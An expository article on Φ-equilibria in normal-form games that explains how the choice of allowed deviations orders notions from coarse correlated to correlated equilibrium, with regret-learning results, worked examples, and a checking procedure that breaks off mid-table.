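# Φ-equilibria: how the allowed deviations order the notions from coarse correlated to correlated equilibrium

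## Games, recommendations and deviations

A Φ-equilibrium is a pattern of joint behaviour in a game that no player can improve on by making a change from a fixed list, Φ. In the more familiar equilibrium that John Nash introduced in 1950, the players choose independently. A Φ-equilibrium also allows their choices to be correlated, as those of drivers are when they watch the same traffic light. A short list of changes gives coarse correlated equilibrium, a weak requirement that simple learning procedures meet. Allowing all possible changes gives correlated equilibrium, which is a good deal stricter. Both notions have been in use since the 1970s.

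### Games and Nash equilibrium

In a normal-form game, $n$ players choose their actions simultaneously. Player $i$ has a finite set $A_i$ of actions and a utility function $u_i$, which gives the player's payoff for each combination $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ of actions. The symbol $a_{-i}$ denotes the actions of everyone except $i$.

Players may also randomise. A mixed strategy $x_i$ is a probability distribution over $A_i$, and a player's expected utility is the average of $u_i$ over all combinations, weighted by their probabilities. A joint distribution of play $\mu$ assigns a probability to every combination $a$. If the players randomise independently, $\mu(a)$ is the product of the individual probabilities $x_i(a_i)$. Most joint distributions do not have this product form, and correlated and coarse correlated equilibria need not have it either.

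In a Nash equilibrium the players randomise independently, and none of them can raise their own expected utility by switching to another strategy while the others keep theirs. The game of chicken shows what this can cost. Two drivers approach a crossing from different streets, and each can stop or go (driver 1's utility comes first in each cell):

| | Driver 2 stops | Driver 2 goes |
|---|---|---|
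| **Driver 1 stops** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Driver 1 goes** | 1, 0 | −5, −5 |

Chicken has exactly three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver always goes and the other always stops, which is safe but favours one side. In the third, both drivers randomise. If driver 2 stops with probability $p$, driver 1 expects $p - 5(1-p) = 6p - 5$ from going and 0 from stopping, so driver 1 is willing to randomise only if $p = 5/6$. By symmetry, both drivers stop with probability 5/6. This equilibrium treats them equally, but each gets 0 on average, and they crash at one crossing in 36.

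### A mediator's recommendation

A trusted third party, the mediator, draws a combination $a$ from a joint distribution $\mu$ and privately tells each player their own part of it. The players know $\mu$ and can ignore what they hear.

In chicken, the mediator can be a traffic light that signals "go" to driver 1 and "stop" to driver 2 with probability 1/2, and the reverse with probability 1/2. Driver 1 gets "stop" only when driver 2 gets "go". If driver 2 obeys, going means a crash and −5 for driver 1, while stopping gives 0, so driver 1 should stop. A driver who gets "go" can likewise be sure that the other will stop, and should go because that gives 1 instead of 0. Each driver earns 1/2 on average and nobody crashes. No pair of independent mixed strategies gives this result, since two drivers who each independently went half the time would both go a quarter of the time.

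A traffic light is a special mediator because each driver can infer the other's signal from their own. A mediator can sometimes do better by leaving the players partly uncertain about each other's recommendations. *Game-Theoretic Learning* (Greenwald, Gondek and colleagues, 2004) uses a version of chicken in which two players who both yield get 6 each and two who both press on get nothing. If only one presses on, that player gets 7 and the other gets 2. Suppose the mediator recommends yielding to both players with probability 1/2, and each of the two one-sided outcomes with probability 1/4. A player who hears "yield" then gives probability 2/3 to the other having heard the same. Obeying is worth $6 \cdot \tfrac{2}{3} + 2 \cdot \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{14}{3}$, and pressing on is worth $7 \cdot \tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{14}{3}$, so the player gains nothing by disobeying. Each player earns 5.25 on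 average, whereas no Nash equilibrium of this game, and no lottery over its Nash equilibria, gives both players more than about 4.67.

Laboratory subjects follow such recommendations, but not always. Forges and Ray (2024) survey fifty years of work on correlation in games in *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’*. They describe a chicken-game experiment by Duffy and Feltovich in which subjects followed about 75% of the recommendations that were in their interest and 53% of those that were not.

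### Deviations and the set Φ

To check whether a player should obey, one has to say what the player could do instead. A deviation is a map $\phi : A_i \to A_i$, which amounts to a rule: whenever you were going to play $a_i$, play $\phi(a_i)$. Let $\Phi_i$ be the set of deviations open to player $i$, and let Φ stand for these sets together. A joint distribution $\mu$ is an ε-Φ-equilibrium if, for every player $i$ and every $\phi \in \Phi_i$,

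$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mu}\big[u_i(\phi(a_i), a_{-i})\big] - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mu}\big[u_i(a)\big] \le \varepsilon .$$

The left-hand side is what player $i$ gains on average by applying $\phi$ while everyone else follows their recommendations. The deviation gap of $\mu$ is the largest such gain over all players and their allowed deviations. If the gap is at or below zero, $\mu$ is an exact Φ-equilibrium.

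In chicken a driver has only four maps to choose from. Obeying the traffic light earns 1/2, and the other maps compare with it as follows:

| Deviation | Average utility | Gain over obeying |
|---|---|---|
| Obey | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always stop | 0 | −0.5 |
| Always go | −2 | −2.5 |
| Do the opposite | −2.5 | −3 |

Nothing on the list helps, so the traffic light is a Φ-equilibrium of chicken for every choice of Φ.

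A Φ-equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) when Φ contains only the constant maps. A constant map assigns the same action to every recommendation, so a player can choose it before hearing what the mediator recommends. When Φ contains all the maps, a player can hear the recommendation first and respond to each one differently, and the Φ-equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium (CE). *Correlated optimin* (2026) accordingly distinguishes the two concepts by the timing of deviations.

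Textbooks usually state the condition for a CE one recommendation at a time: given that player $i$ has heard $a_i$, no other action has a higher expected utility. This is equivalent to the condition on maps. If the player could gain by disobeying some recommendation, the map that changes only that one would be profitable, and if no single change is profitable, no combination of changes is either.

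In Chicken, every CCE is also a CE. Forges and Ray note that the two notions coincide whenever every player has just two actions, and the table above shows why. "Always stop" changes only what the driver does on hearing "go", and "always go" changes only what the driver does on hearing "stop". The gain from doing the opposite of each recommendation is the sum of those two gains. So if neither constant map gives the driver a positive gain, none of the four maps does.

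With three actions the concepts come apart. Forges and Ray take this example from the economists Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| **Middle** | 1, 4 | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |

Let the mediator choose one of the three diagonal cells, each with probability 1/3. The row player then earns $(3+7+2)/3 = 4$ on average. Committing in advance to Top or Middle would earn 8/3, and committing to Bottom would earn 1. The column player's figures are the same up to relabelling, so the distribution is a CCE. But a row player who hears "Bottom" knows that the column player has heard "Right", and can earn 4 instead of 2 by playing Top. This deviation raises the row player's average payoff by 2/3, so the distribution is not a CE. The game's only CE is Top and Left with probability 1, which gives each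 player 3. Both players would earn more from the mediator's lottery if they could commit to following the recommendations before hearing them.

Every Nash equilibrium is a CE. *Correlated optimin* explains that when players randomise independently, a player's own recommendation reveals nothing about the others, so an action that was a best response before the recommendation is still one afterwards. Nash proved that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, so every finite game also has a Φ-equilibrium, whatever Φ is. Enlarging Φ either shrinks the set of equilibria or leaves it unchanged. *On the Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2026) says that a richer Φ means a stronger solution concept.

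### From regret to equilibrium

So far a mediator has supplied the correlation. Repeated play can supply it too. Suppose the same players meet for $T$ rounds, and in round $t$ player $i$ uses the mixed strategy $x_i^t$ while the others use $x_{-i}^t$. Write $\phi(x_i)$ for the mixed strategy that results from drawing an action from $x_i$ and then applying $\phi$ to it. Player $i$'s Φ-regret is

$$R_i^T = \max_{\phi \in \Phi_i} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[u_i(\phi(x_i^t), x_{-i}^t) - u_i(x_i^t, x_{-i}^t)\big],$$

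which is how much more the player would have earned by applying the best single deviation in every round. For constant maps this quantity has the name external regret. For maps that change one action and leave the rest alone it is internal regret, and for all maps on actions it is swap regret. The sum leaves the other players' past moves as they were, and so takes no account of how they might have reacted.

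Let $\bar\mu$ be the time-averaged joint play, which is the distribution of the action profile obtained by picking one of the $T$ rounds uniformly at random and drawing each player's action independently from the strategy that player used in that round. If $R_i^T \le \varepsilon T$ for every player $i$, then $\bar\mu$ is an ε-Φ-equilibrium.

To prove it, fix a player $i$ and a deviation $\phi \in \Phi_i$. Then

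$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \bar\mu}\big[u_i(\phi(a_i), a_{-i}) - u_i(a)\big] = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[u_i(\phi(x_i^t), x_{-i}^t) - u_i(x_i^t, x_{-i}^t)\big] \le \frac{R_i^T}{T} \le \varepsilon .$$

The equality holds because we draw from $\bar\mu$ by first drawing a round, and the players act independently within each round. The first inequality holds because $R_i^T$ is the maximum of such sums over $\Phi_i$. Since $i$ and $\phi$ were arbitrary, this completes the proof.

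The argument does not depend on how the players chose their strategies or on what Φ contains, a point Farina makes explicitly in *Learning in games* (MIT lecture notes, 2024). Taking the maximum over deviations on both sides also shows that the deviation gap of $\bar\mu$ is exactly the largest average regret among the players, so one player with large average regret is enough to make the gap large. *Proximal Regret and Proximal Correlated Equilibria* (2025) states the theorem for games in which a strategy is a point in a continuous set. There $\bar\mu$ is a distribution over the strategies themselves, and the proof still requires only averaging over rounds.

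An algorithm has "no regret" if its regret grows more slowly than $T$, so that regret per round shrinks to zero or below. When every player uses such an algorithm, the average joint play approaches the set of Φ-equilibria.

### What converges

The theorem concerns the average of the joint play; the play itself need not converge. Suppose two drivers alternate, one going in odd rounds and the other in even rounds, so that their behaviour never settles down. Over an even number of rounds each earns $T/2$, while always going would have earned $-2T$ and always stopping 0, so neither has any regret. Their average joint play is exactly the traffic-light distribution, although no mediator was involved.

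The average has to keep each round's actions together. Each driver goes in half the rounds, but treating those two frequencies as independent would give a crash probability of 1/4 and an expected utility of −1, and a driver could then gain 1 by always stopping. Two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, are an exception. Farina notes that if both players have no external regret in such a game, their separate average strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium.

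Hart and Mas-Colell (2000), in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, studied regret-matching, in which a player switches from the current action to each alternative with probability proportional to the regret for not having used it. They proved that if all players do this, the empirical distribution of play (the record of how often each combination of actions occurred) converges with probability one to the set of correlated equilibria. This is weaker than convergence to a point, since the distribution can keep moving within the set.

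No-regret algorithms can lead play to an equilibrium or produce cyclic and even chaotic trajectories, depending on how they are tuned, as Hsieh, Antonakopoulos and Mertikopoulos (2021) point out in *Adaptive learning in continuous games*. Swenson, Kar and Xavier (2015), in *Strong Convergence to Mixed Equilibria in Fictitious Play*, regard convergence of the time average as only a weak form of learning, and also require each period's strategies to approach equilibrium. They modify fictitious play, in which players respond to the past frequencies of their opponents' actions, to meet this stronger requirement. Guaranteeing that players behave well in round $T$, and not merely on average up to round $T$, requires a result of this kind, because low regret does not ensure it.

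### Where the concepts came from

The study of regret is older than the equilibria it leads to. In 1957 the statistician James Hannan studied a player who faces the same game repeatedly and at each stage plays a smoothed best response to the opponents' past play. In the long run, such a player earns on average at least as much as the best fixed action would have earned against the opponents' observed frequencies, a property now called no external regret. According to *A Conversation with James Hannan* (Gilliland and Ramamoorthi, 2010), few people knew the details of the work, perhaps because of the cryptic style and notation of Hannan's paper, and computer scientists rediscovered it in the 1990s. The name "Hannan consistency" for no external regret may come from a 2001 paper by Hart and Mas-Colell.

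*Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (Aumann, 1974) introduced correlated equilibrium as something of a by-product. Forges and Ray explain that Aumann mainly wanted to know what happens when players base their choices on events whose probabilities they may disagree about, such as horse races and elections. Correlation with agreed probabilities was a special case. The paper does not explicitly include a mediator; the players observe different facts about the state of the world. A later result introduced the mediator, showing that private recommendations can reproduce the outcome of any such arrangement.

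Moulin and Vial introduced the version with advance commitment in 1978 as a way to improve on Nash equilibrium, and described it only as a simple extension of Aumann's correlation schemes. Others later arrived at the same set of distributions through no-regret learning and named it the Hannan set. The term "coarse correlated equilibrium" appeared in a 2004 book by Peyton Young.

In *A General Class of No-Regret Learning Algorithms and Game-Theoretic Equilibria*, Greenwald and Jafari (2003) defined both Φ-regret and Φ-equilibrium with the set of transformations, Φ, as a parameter. They proved that if every player uses a no-Φ-regret algorithm, the empirical distribution of play converges to the set of Φ-equilibria.

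### Why a larger Φ means a more rational player

Farina describes the size of Φ as a natural measure of how "rational" a player is. A player has learnt to play a game if, looking back over the whole history, they can find no systematic change to their own play that would have earned them more. How demanding this test is depends on which changes the player considers.

Suppose the two players in Moulin and Vial's game cycle through the diagonal: Top and Left, then Middle and Centre, then Bottom and Right, and round again. The row player earns 4 per round, while the best fixed action would have earned 8/3, so the player has no regret when Φ contains only constant deviations. If Φ is enlarged to include deviations that replace one action with another, the same history does leave regret, because playing Top whenever the player chose Bottom would have added 2 every third round.

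Having no regret is a weak form of rationality. The changes in Φ depend only on what the player was about to do, not on the round, so a player with no regret may still have missed an opportunity in a particular round that none of these changes could have exploited. An absence of regret also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Two drivers who stop with probability 5/6 in every round have no regret under any Φ, yet they earn nothing on average and sometimes crash. In 1987, Aumann instead derived correlated equilibrium without appealing to hindsight, from players who maximise expected utility given what they know.

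## Choosing a deviation set and ordering the equilibria it gives

Each deviation $\phi$ in Φ adds one inequality, $G_i(\phi) \le 0$, to the definition of a Φ-equilibrium, where $G_i(\phi)$ is player $i$'s expected gain from $\phi$ under a joint distribution $\mu$. If Φ′ contains Φ, a distribution that satisfies the inequalities for Φ′ also satisfies those for Φ, so every Φ′-equilibrium is a Φ-equilibrium.

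At least one distribution satisfies all the inequalities, however many there are, because each Nash equilibrium is a CE and so satisfies the inequality for every map.

### Constant, internal and swap deviations

Three sets of deviations come up again and again. For a player with $m$ actions they have the following sizes:

| Set | What its maps do | Number of maps | $m = 3$ | $m = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
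| Constant | Play one action whatever the recommendation | $m$ | 3 | 10 |
| Internal | Replace one action by another and keep the rest | $m(m-1)$ | 6 | 90 |
| Swap | Anything | $m^m$ | 27 | $10^{10}$ |

The swap set contains both the constant maps and the internal maps. But with three or more actions, a constant map is not an internal map, because it changes $m-1$ recommendations and an internal map changes only one. We therefore can't use nesting alone to compare the equilibria for constant maps with those for internal maps. We also need to know which maps can be added to a set without changing its equilibria.

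### Enlargements that change nothing

A player could randomise over deviations, applying $\phi_k$ with probability $\lambda_k$. The expected gain is then the weighted average $\sum_k \lambda_k G_i(\phi_k)$, which cannot exceed the largest individual gain. In *Computational Rationalization*, Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2013) leave randomised deviations out of their sets because randomising has no strategic advantage if the others follow their recommendations.

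Some authors also allow randomized deviations. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games* (2025) represents a deviation as a matrix whose entry $\phi(a,b)$ is the probability of playing $b$ after the recommendation $a$. The set for CE then consists of all matrices with non-negative entries whose rows sum to one, and the set for CCE contains only those with identical rows. Both sets are infinite, but they give the same equilibria as the $m^m$ swap maps and the $m$ constant maps, respectively. Drawing a replacement for each action independently from its row produces a random swap map, so every matrix in the CE set is a mixture of swap maps. If the rows are identical, a single draw can be used for all actions, so the matrix is a mixture of constant maps.

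Obeying has a gain of zero, so we can also add it to any Φ without changing the equilibria. We can likewise add deviations that a player applies only some of the time. A player who applies $\phi$ one time in a hundred and otherwise obeys gains $G_i(\phi)/100$. If we replaced every map in Φ with such a mixture, the exact equilibria would stay the same, but the deviation gap would be a hundred times smaller. A small gap is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which Φ it refers to.

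Finally, gains add up across recommendations. Let $\phi_{a \to b}$ be the internal map that replaces $a$ by $b$. For any map $\phi$,

$$G_i(\phi) = \sum_{a \in A_i} G_i\big(\phi_{a \to \phi(a)}\big).$$

This holds because the expectation in $G_i(\phi)$ splits into one part for each recommendation $a$, and $\phi_{a \to \phi(a)}$ agrees with $\phi$ at $a$ and leaves every other recommendation unchanged. So if no internal map has a positive gain, no map does. Marks (2008), in *No-Regret Learning and Game-Theoretic Equilibria*, uses this identity to prove that the internal and swap sets have the same equilibria, the correlated equilibria. For a player with ten actions, this means checking 90 inequalities instead of ten billion. The gain of a constant map is also a sum of internal gains, so every CE is a CCE.

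All of these cases follow one rule. Deviations can be written as matrices, with the identity matrix $I$ standing for obeying. Adding a map $\phi'$ to a finite set $\Phi_i$ leaves the equilibria of every game unchanged exactly when $\phi' - I$ is a sum of non-negative multiples of the matrices $\phi - I$ with $\phi \in \Phi_i$. In that case, $G_i(\phi')$ is the sum of the gains $G_i(\phi)$ with the same multipliers. None of these gains is positive in a Φ-equilibrium, so $G_i(\phi')$ isn't either.

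If it is not such a sum, the separating hyperplane theorem gives a matrix $W$ for which $\sum_{a,b} W(a,b)\,(\phi - I)(a,b)$ is at most zero for every $\phi \in \Phi_i$ but positive for $\phi'$. We can turn $W$ into a game where player 1 earns $W(a,b)$ for playing $b$ when player 2 plays $a$, and player 2 always earns 0. The mediator picks one of the $m$ actions uniformly at random and recommends it to both players. Player 1's gain from any map is then the sum above divided by $m$, so the distribution is a Φ-equilibrium, but adding $\phi'$ to player 1's set rules it out.

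### Approximate equilibria and large action sets

The internal and swap sets have the same exact equilibria, but their approximate equilibria can be very different. A swap's gain is a sum of up to $m$ internal gains, so if no internal map gains more than ε, a swap can still gain up to $m$ε. Waugh and colleagues prove this bound for joint distributions. For histories of play, *On Local Regret* (2012) likewise states that swap regret is at least internal regret and at most $m$ times as large.

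The factor $m$ is attainable. Suppose two players each name a number from 1 to $m$. Player 1 earns 1 if the numbers match and 0 otherwise, and player 2 always earns 0. The mediator draws $k$ uniformly at random, recommends $k$ to player 2, and recommends $k-1$ to player 1 (or $m$ if $k = 1$). If player 1 obeys, they never win. They would always win by adding one to every recommendation and replacing $m$ by 1, so the gap for swaps is 1. An internal map corrects only one recommendation, which comes up with probability $1/m$, so the internal gap is $1/m$. When $m = 1000$, player 1 is within 0.001 of equilibrium under internal deviations, even though they never win.

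Players can approximately meet the internal standard without regard to the game's payoffs. Peng and Rubinstein (2023), in *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria*, note that if every player mixes uniformly over $n$ actions, the result is a $1/n$-approximate correlated equilibrium with respect to single-action deviations. Each action is recommended with probability $1/n$, so if payoffs lie between 0 and 1, changing the response to one recommendation gains at most $1/n$.

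This matters most when an action is a plan. Fifty yes-or-no decisions give $2^{50}$ plans, about $10^{15}$, and a player who picks one at random has an internal gap of at most about $10^{-15}$, however badly the plans perform. The general bound guarantees a swap gap below 0.01 only if the internal gap is below about $10^{-17}$. Similarly, a learner who plays a different action in every round has internal regret per round of at most $1/T$, because no internal map would have changed more than one round.

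Small internal regret doesn't guarantee small external regret. Suppose one action always has payoff 1 and the other $n-1$ have payoff 0. A player who mixes uniformly can gain at most $1/n$ from an internal deviation, but would gain $1 - 1/n$ by always playing the good action. So an approximate equilibrium for internal deviations can be far from an approximate CCE, even though every exact one is a CCE. *Computational Lower Bounds for Regret Minimization in Normal-Form Games* (2024) notes that the literature defines correlated equilibrium with either internal or swap deviations. In large games, only the swap definition, which Peng and Rubinstein use, guarantees that an approximate CE is also an approximate CCE.

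### Notions between CCE and CE

CCE lets a player deviate only before hearing anything, and CE lets them hear the whole recommendation first. An intermediate notion divides $A_i$ into cells and has the mediator first tell the player only which cell the recommendation lies in. The player then either commits to obeying the recommendation or chooses one action to play regardless of it. The corresponding Φ consists of the maps that, on each cell, are either constant or the identity.

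With a single cell of all the actions, Φ consists of the constant maps and obeying, and the equilibria are the CCE. If every action has its own cell, Φ contains all maps and the equilibria are the CE. Splitting a cell keeps every map in Φ and may add more, since a map that is constant on a cell, or leaves it alone, does the same on each of its parts. A finer partition therefore gives the same equilibria or fewer. Gains add up across cells, so with $k$ cells we need to test only the $km$ maps that send every action in one cell to a single action and leave the other cells alone.

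The number-matching game with four numbers shows the family at work. Player 2's number is uniformly random, and two careless mediators each mix up a pair of numbers when they speak to player 1:

| Player 2's number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator A recommends | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Mediator B recommends | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

With either mediator an obedient player 1 wins half the time, while any fixed number would win a quarter of the time. Player 1's deviation gap depends on the partition as follows:

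| Player 1 can distinguish | Gap with A | Gap with B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| {1, 2} from {3, 4} | 1/4 | 0 |
| {1, 4} from {2, 3} | 0 | 1/4 |
| Every number | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Mediator A's errors both lie in the cell {3, 4}. A player told that the recommendation is in that cell knows that obeying will lose, and can win half of those rounds by always saying 3. Mediator B's errors are in different cells of this partition, so obeying wins half the time within each cell, and always saying the same number does no better. The partition into {1, 4} and {2, 3} reverses these results, so A gives an equilibrium and B does not. Neither partition gives a stricter notion than the other, so the notions between CCE and CE are only partially ordered.

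Some intermediate equilibrium notions are specific to game trees, and *Efficient Φ-Regret Minimization with Low-Degree Swap Deviations in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) proves that one family of them is a strict hierarchy.

### When CCE and CE coincide

CCE and CE coincide in chicken, and in every other game where all players have two actions, because the sets of internal and constant deviations are then identical. An ε-CCE of such a game is always a 2ε-CE but not always an ε-CE, because a swap can combine the gains of both constant maps.

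*A Lyapunov Optimization Approach to Repeated Stochastic Games* (2013) compares the number of inequalities in CCE and CE. CCE needs $\sum_i |A_i|$ inequalities. If every player has at least two actions, this is never more than CE needs, and the counts are equal only if every player has exactly two. *Small-Support Approximate Correlated Equilibria* (2013) constructs a game for $2n$ players with two actions each in which every CE puts positive probability on at least $n$ combinations of actions. Because each player has only two actions, the same bound holds for every CCE.

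Merely duplicating an action can destroy the coincidence. Brandl (2026), in *Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium*, considers a row player who earns 1 at Top and Left or at Bottom and Right, and 0 otherwise, while the column player always earns 0. Suppose the mediator always recommends Top and chooses Left or Right with equal probability. The row player earns 1/2 either way, so this is a CE. Now add a second copy of Top, with identical payoffs, and let the mediator recommend:

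| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| **Copy of Top** | 0 | 1/3 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 0 |

Obeying still earns 1/2, and so does committing to Bottom, so the distribution is a CCE. But a row player who hears "Copy of Top" can infer that the column player has heard "Right", and should play Bottom. The choice between two identical actions reveals information that the row player can use in a CE deviation but not in a CCE deviation.

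Brandl turns this contrast into an axiomatic characterisation. Both CE and CCE always return a non-empty convex set and respond continuously to changes in payoffs. If either selects the same distribution in two games, it also selects that distribution in a game whose payoffs are an average of theirs. CE is the only concept with these properties that also never recommends a strictly dominated action (one that another action beats whatever the other players do) and treats copies as interchangeable when they carry the same information. CCE is the only concept with the shared properties that also treats copies as interchangeable regardless of the information they carry and recommends a dominant action whenever one exists.

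A CCE can include dominated actions, unlike a correlated equilibrium. Suppose player 2 chooses heads or tails at random, and player 1 either guesses, earning 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, or pays a fine of 1 without guessing. A mediator recommends the correct side nine times in ten and the fine otherwise. Player 1 earns $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$ on average by obeying, but only 0.5 by always making the same guess. This is a CCE if player 2 is indifferent, even though either guess is always better than the fine. Under a coarse Φ, player 1 must follow all of the advice or none of it, so he cannot replace only the fine with a guess.

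### Two-player zero-sum games

In two-player zero-sum games CCE and CE can still differ, but the difference affects neither the players' payoffs nor their individual strategies. Let $r$ be the row player's payoff, which the column player loses, and let $v$ be the value of the game, the average payoff that the row player can guarantee and the column player can hold them to. Take a CCE $\mu$ in which the row player's actions have the overall frequencies $x$ and the column player's have $y$. Since neither player gains from a constant deviation,

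$$v \le \max_a r(a, y) \le r(\mu) \le \min_b r(x, b) \le v .$$

These quantities are therefore all equal. The payoff is $v$, $x$ guarantees the row player at least $v$, and $y$ guarantees that the column player loses no more than $v$, so $(x, y)$ is a Nash equilibrium. By the same argument, if the deviation gap is ε, the payoff is within ε of $v$ and each player's guarantee is within 2ε of $v$.

Marks shows that the joint distribution can still fail to be a CE. The row player's payoffs are

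| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 0 | 2 |

and the mediator picks Top and Left or Bottom and Middle, each with probability 1/2. Committing to Right would cost the column player 1/2 on average, so this is a CCE. But on hearing "Left" the column player knows that the row player will play Top, and would gain 1 by switching to Right. The distribution has correlated two optimal strategies in a way that one player could exploit. If the players use the same strategies independently, that opportunity disappears. For someone who only wants the value and a pair of optimal strategies, constant deviations are enough.

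### No Φ goes beyond correlated equilibrium

Besides swap maps, one could allow any linear map from a player's set of mixed strategies into itself as a deviation. Such a map is determined by the mixed strategy to which it sends each of the $m$ pure actions. Writing these mixed strategies as rows gives a matrix whose rows are probability distributions, and every such matrix is a mixture of swap maps. A swap's gain is in turn a sum of internal gains. So allowing all linear maps gives the same equilibria as allowing only internal deviations, and no Φ made up of linear maps gives a notion stricter than CE.

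In a matrix game, the choice of Φ can make the equilibrium notion weaker than CE but not stronger. Greenwald and Jafari, in *A General Class of No-Regret Algorithms and Game-Theoretic Equilibria*, called it perhaps surprising that no-internal-regret learning is the strongest kind in their framework. Marks recalls that an original goal of the research was to find a more powerful equilibrium concept. He concedes that the result casts doubt on the general framework, whose value becomes evident only in games with convex strategy sets and in game trees.

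### Why no Φ gives exactly the Nash equilibria

For a fixed deviation, the gain $G_i(\phi)$ is linear in $\mu$, so if two distributions both give a gain of at most zero, any mixture of them does too. The set of Φ-equilibria is therefore convex for every Φ, while the set of Nash equilibria often isn't. In chicken, it is a Nash equilibrium for one driver to go and the other to stop, and so is the reverse. An even mixture of the two is the traffic light, which is not a Nash equilibrium because it correlates the drivers. Both Nash equilibria are Φ-equilibria for every Φ, so the traffic light is too.

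Greenwald and colleagues conclude that having no Φ-regret does not in general guarantee that a learning algorithm converges to Nash equilibrium. For example, the drivers who alternate between going and stopping have no regret for any map on actions, but their average play matches the traffic light's distribution, which is not a Nash equilibrium.

Nash equilibrium is distinguished by a requirement that the players' choices under $\mu$ be independent, as Piliouras, Rowland and colleagues (2021) explain in *Evolutionary Dynamics and Φ-Regret Minimization in Games*. With this restriction, constant deviations suffice, since a CCE with independent choices is a Nash equilibrium, and enlarging Φ has no further effect. Convexity is also the property that excludes Nash equilibrium from Brandl's characterisation of CE. Brandl defends convexity by arguing that someone unsure which of two plausible mediators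 is at work should not have to rule out the mixture.

### Deviations that depend on the mixed strategy

So far, a deviation has responded to the action that the player was about to take. But a learner who randomises chooses a mixed strategy $x^t$ in each round and then draws an action from it, so a deviation could respond to $x^t$ itself. *Full Swap Regret and Discretized Calibration* (Fishelson, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) defines full swap regret by comparing the learner with the best map, linear or not, from a convex strategy set to itself. *Hindsight rationality and regret minimization* (Farina, 2021) uses plain "swap regret" when the comparison is with all maps from the strategy set to itself, which is the same as full swap regret if the strategies are mixed.

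Suppose a player guesses a coin that shows heads in odd rounds and tails in even rounds. The player says "heads" with probability 0.6 in odd rounds and 0.4 in even rounds, and so wins 60% of the time. Over an even number of rounds the alternatives would have done as follows:

| Deviation | Share of rounds won |
|---|---|
| Obey | 0.6 |
| Always say the same side | 0.5 |
| Say the opposite of the action drawn | 0.4 |
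| Say "heads" if $x^t$ favours heads, otherwise "tails" | 1 |

The player has no swap regret, but has full swap regret of 0.4 per round. The mixed strategy shows whether the round is odd or even, while a single action drawn from it gives only noisy evidence. The last deviation sends the mixtures with 0.6 and 0.4 on heads to opposite pure actions. No swap map on actions can reproduce this, because a linear map that separated two such close mixtures so widely would give some other mixtures probabilities below 0 or above 1.

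This is consistent with CE being the strongest notion in a matrix game. Suppose a mediator recommends mixed strategies and the players draw actions from them independently. If no map on mixed strategies is profitable, no swap map on actions is profitable either, so the resulting distribution over actions is a CE. Conversely, any CE can arise this way from a mediator who recommends only pure actions, because a map on mixed strategies then only chooses a mixed replacement for each action. Having no full swap regret is therefore a stricter condition on a player's history, but it gives the same set of distributions over actions.

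Piliouras and colleagues study regret of this kind with deviations that divide the space of mixed strategies into regions. They prove that replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary biology in which actions become more frequent when they earn more than average, minimises the strongest form of Φ-regret in generic games with two players and two actions each. Their experiments on 144 such games agree with the theorem. External regret would not have captured part of this good behaviour, because it is averaged over the whole history regardless of which mixed strategy the player was using at the time.

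Extending a deviation from actions to mixed strategies can be ambiguous outside matrix games. In *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025) point out that a mixed strategy in a matrix game splits into pure actions in only one way, so a swap of actions extends to mixed strategies without ambiguity. If the strategy set is a square, its centre is an even mixture of either pair of opposite corners, so a map that moves the corners may send the centre to two different places, depending on which pair is used. Restricting Φ to linear maps removes the ambiguity, as does having the player choose a distribution over the corners, but in such games the two remedies lead to different notions of equilibrium.

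## Checking a distribution or a history of play

To check a joint distribution $\mu$ in a matrix game, one table per player is enough, whichever Φ is at issue. For each pair of player $i$'s actions $a$ and $b$, let

$$g_i(a,b) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \mu(a, a_{-i})\,\big[u_i(b, a_{-i}) - u_i(a, a_{-i})\big].$$

This is the player's average gain from playing $b$ whenever the mediator recommends $a$, and obeying otherwise. A deviation $\phi$ therefore gains $\sum_a g_i(a, \phi(a))$. The check has three steps:

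1. Fix a player and fill in the table $g_i$.
2. Find the largest total gain that any deviation in the player's Φ can collect from the table.
3. Repeat for the other players. The largest result is the deviation gap.

For the usual sets of deviations, the second step is short:

| Deviations | Largest gain |
|---|---|
| Constant | The largest column total |
| Internal | The largest entry off the diagonal |
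| Swap | The sum of the row maxima |
| Constant or obedient on each cell of a partition | For each cell, the largest column total over its rows, or 0 if that is negative; then add up the cells |

We can find the best swap without checking every swap map, by picking the best replacement in each row. To test exactly for CE, we only need to look for a positive entry, because checking internal deviations is enough. The row maxima also give the size of the swap gap. If $\mu$ gives positive probability to $s$ combinations of actions, filling in the table for a player with $m$ actions takes about $sm$ payoff comparisons.

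### A four-action example

Suppose two players have four actions each, and the row player's payoffs are

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **2** | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **3** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **4** | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The column player's payoffs are the mirror image, so that each player earns 3 by playing 3 against 1 or 4 against 2. The mediator recommends 1 to both players with probability 1/2 and 2 to both with probability 1/2. Each earns 2 by obeying. The row player's gains are

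| Recommendation | Play 1 | Play 2 | Play 3 | Play 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
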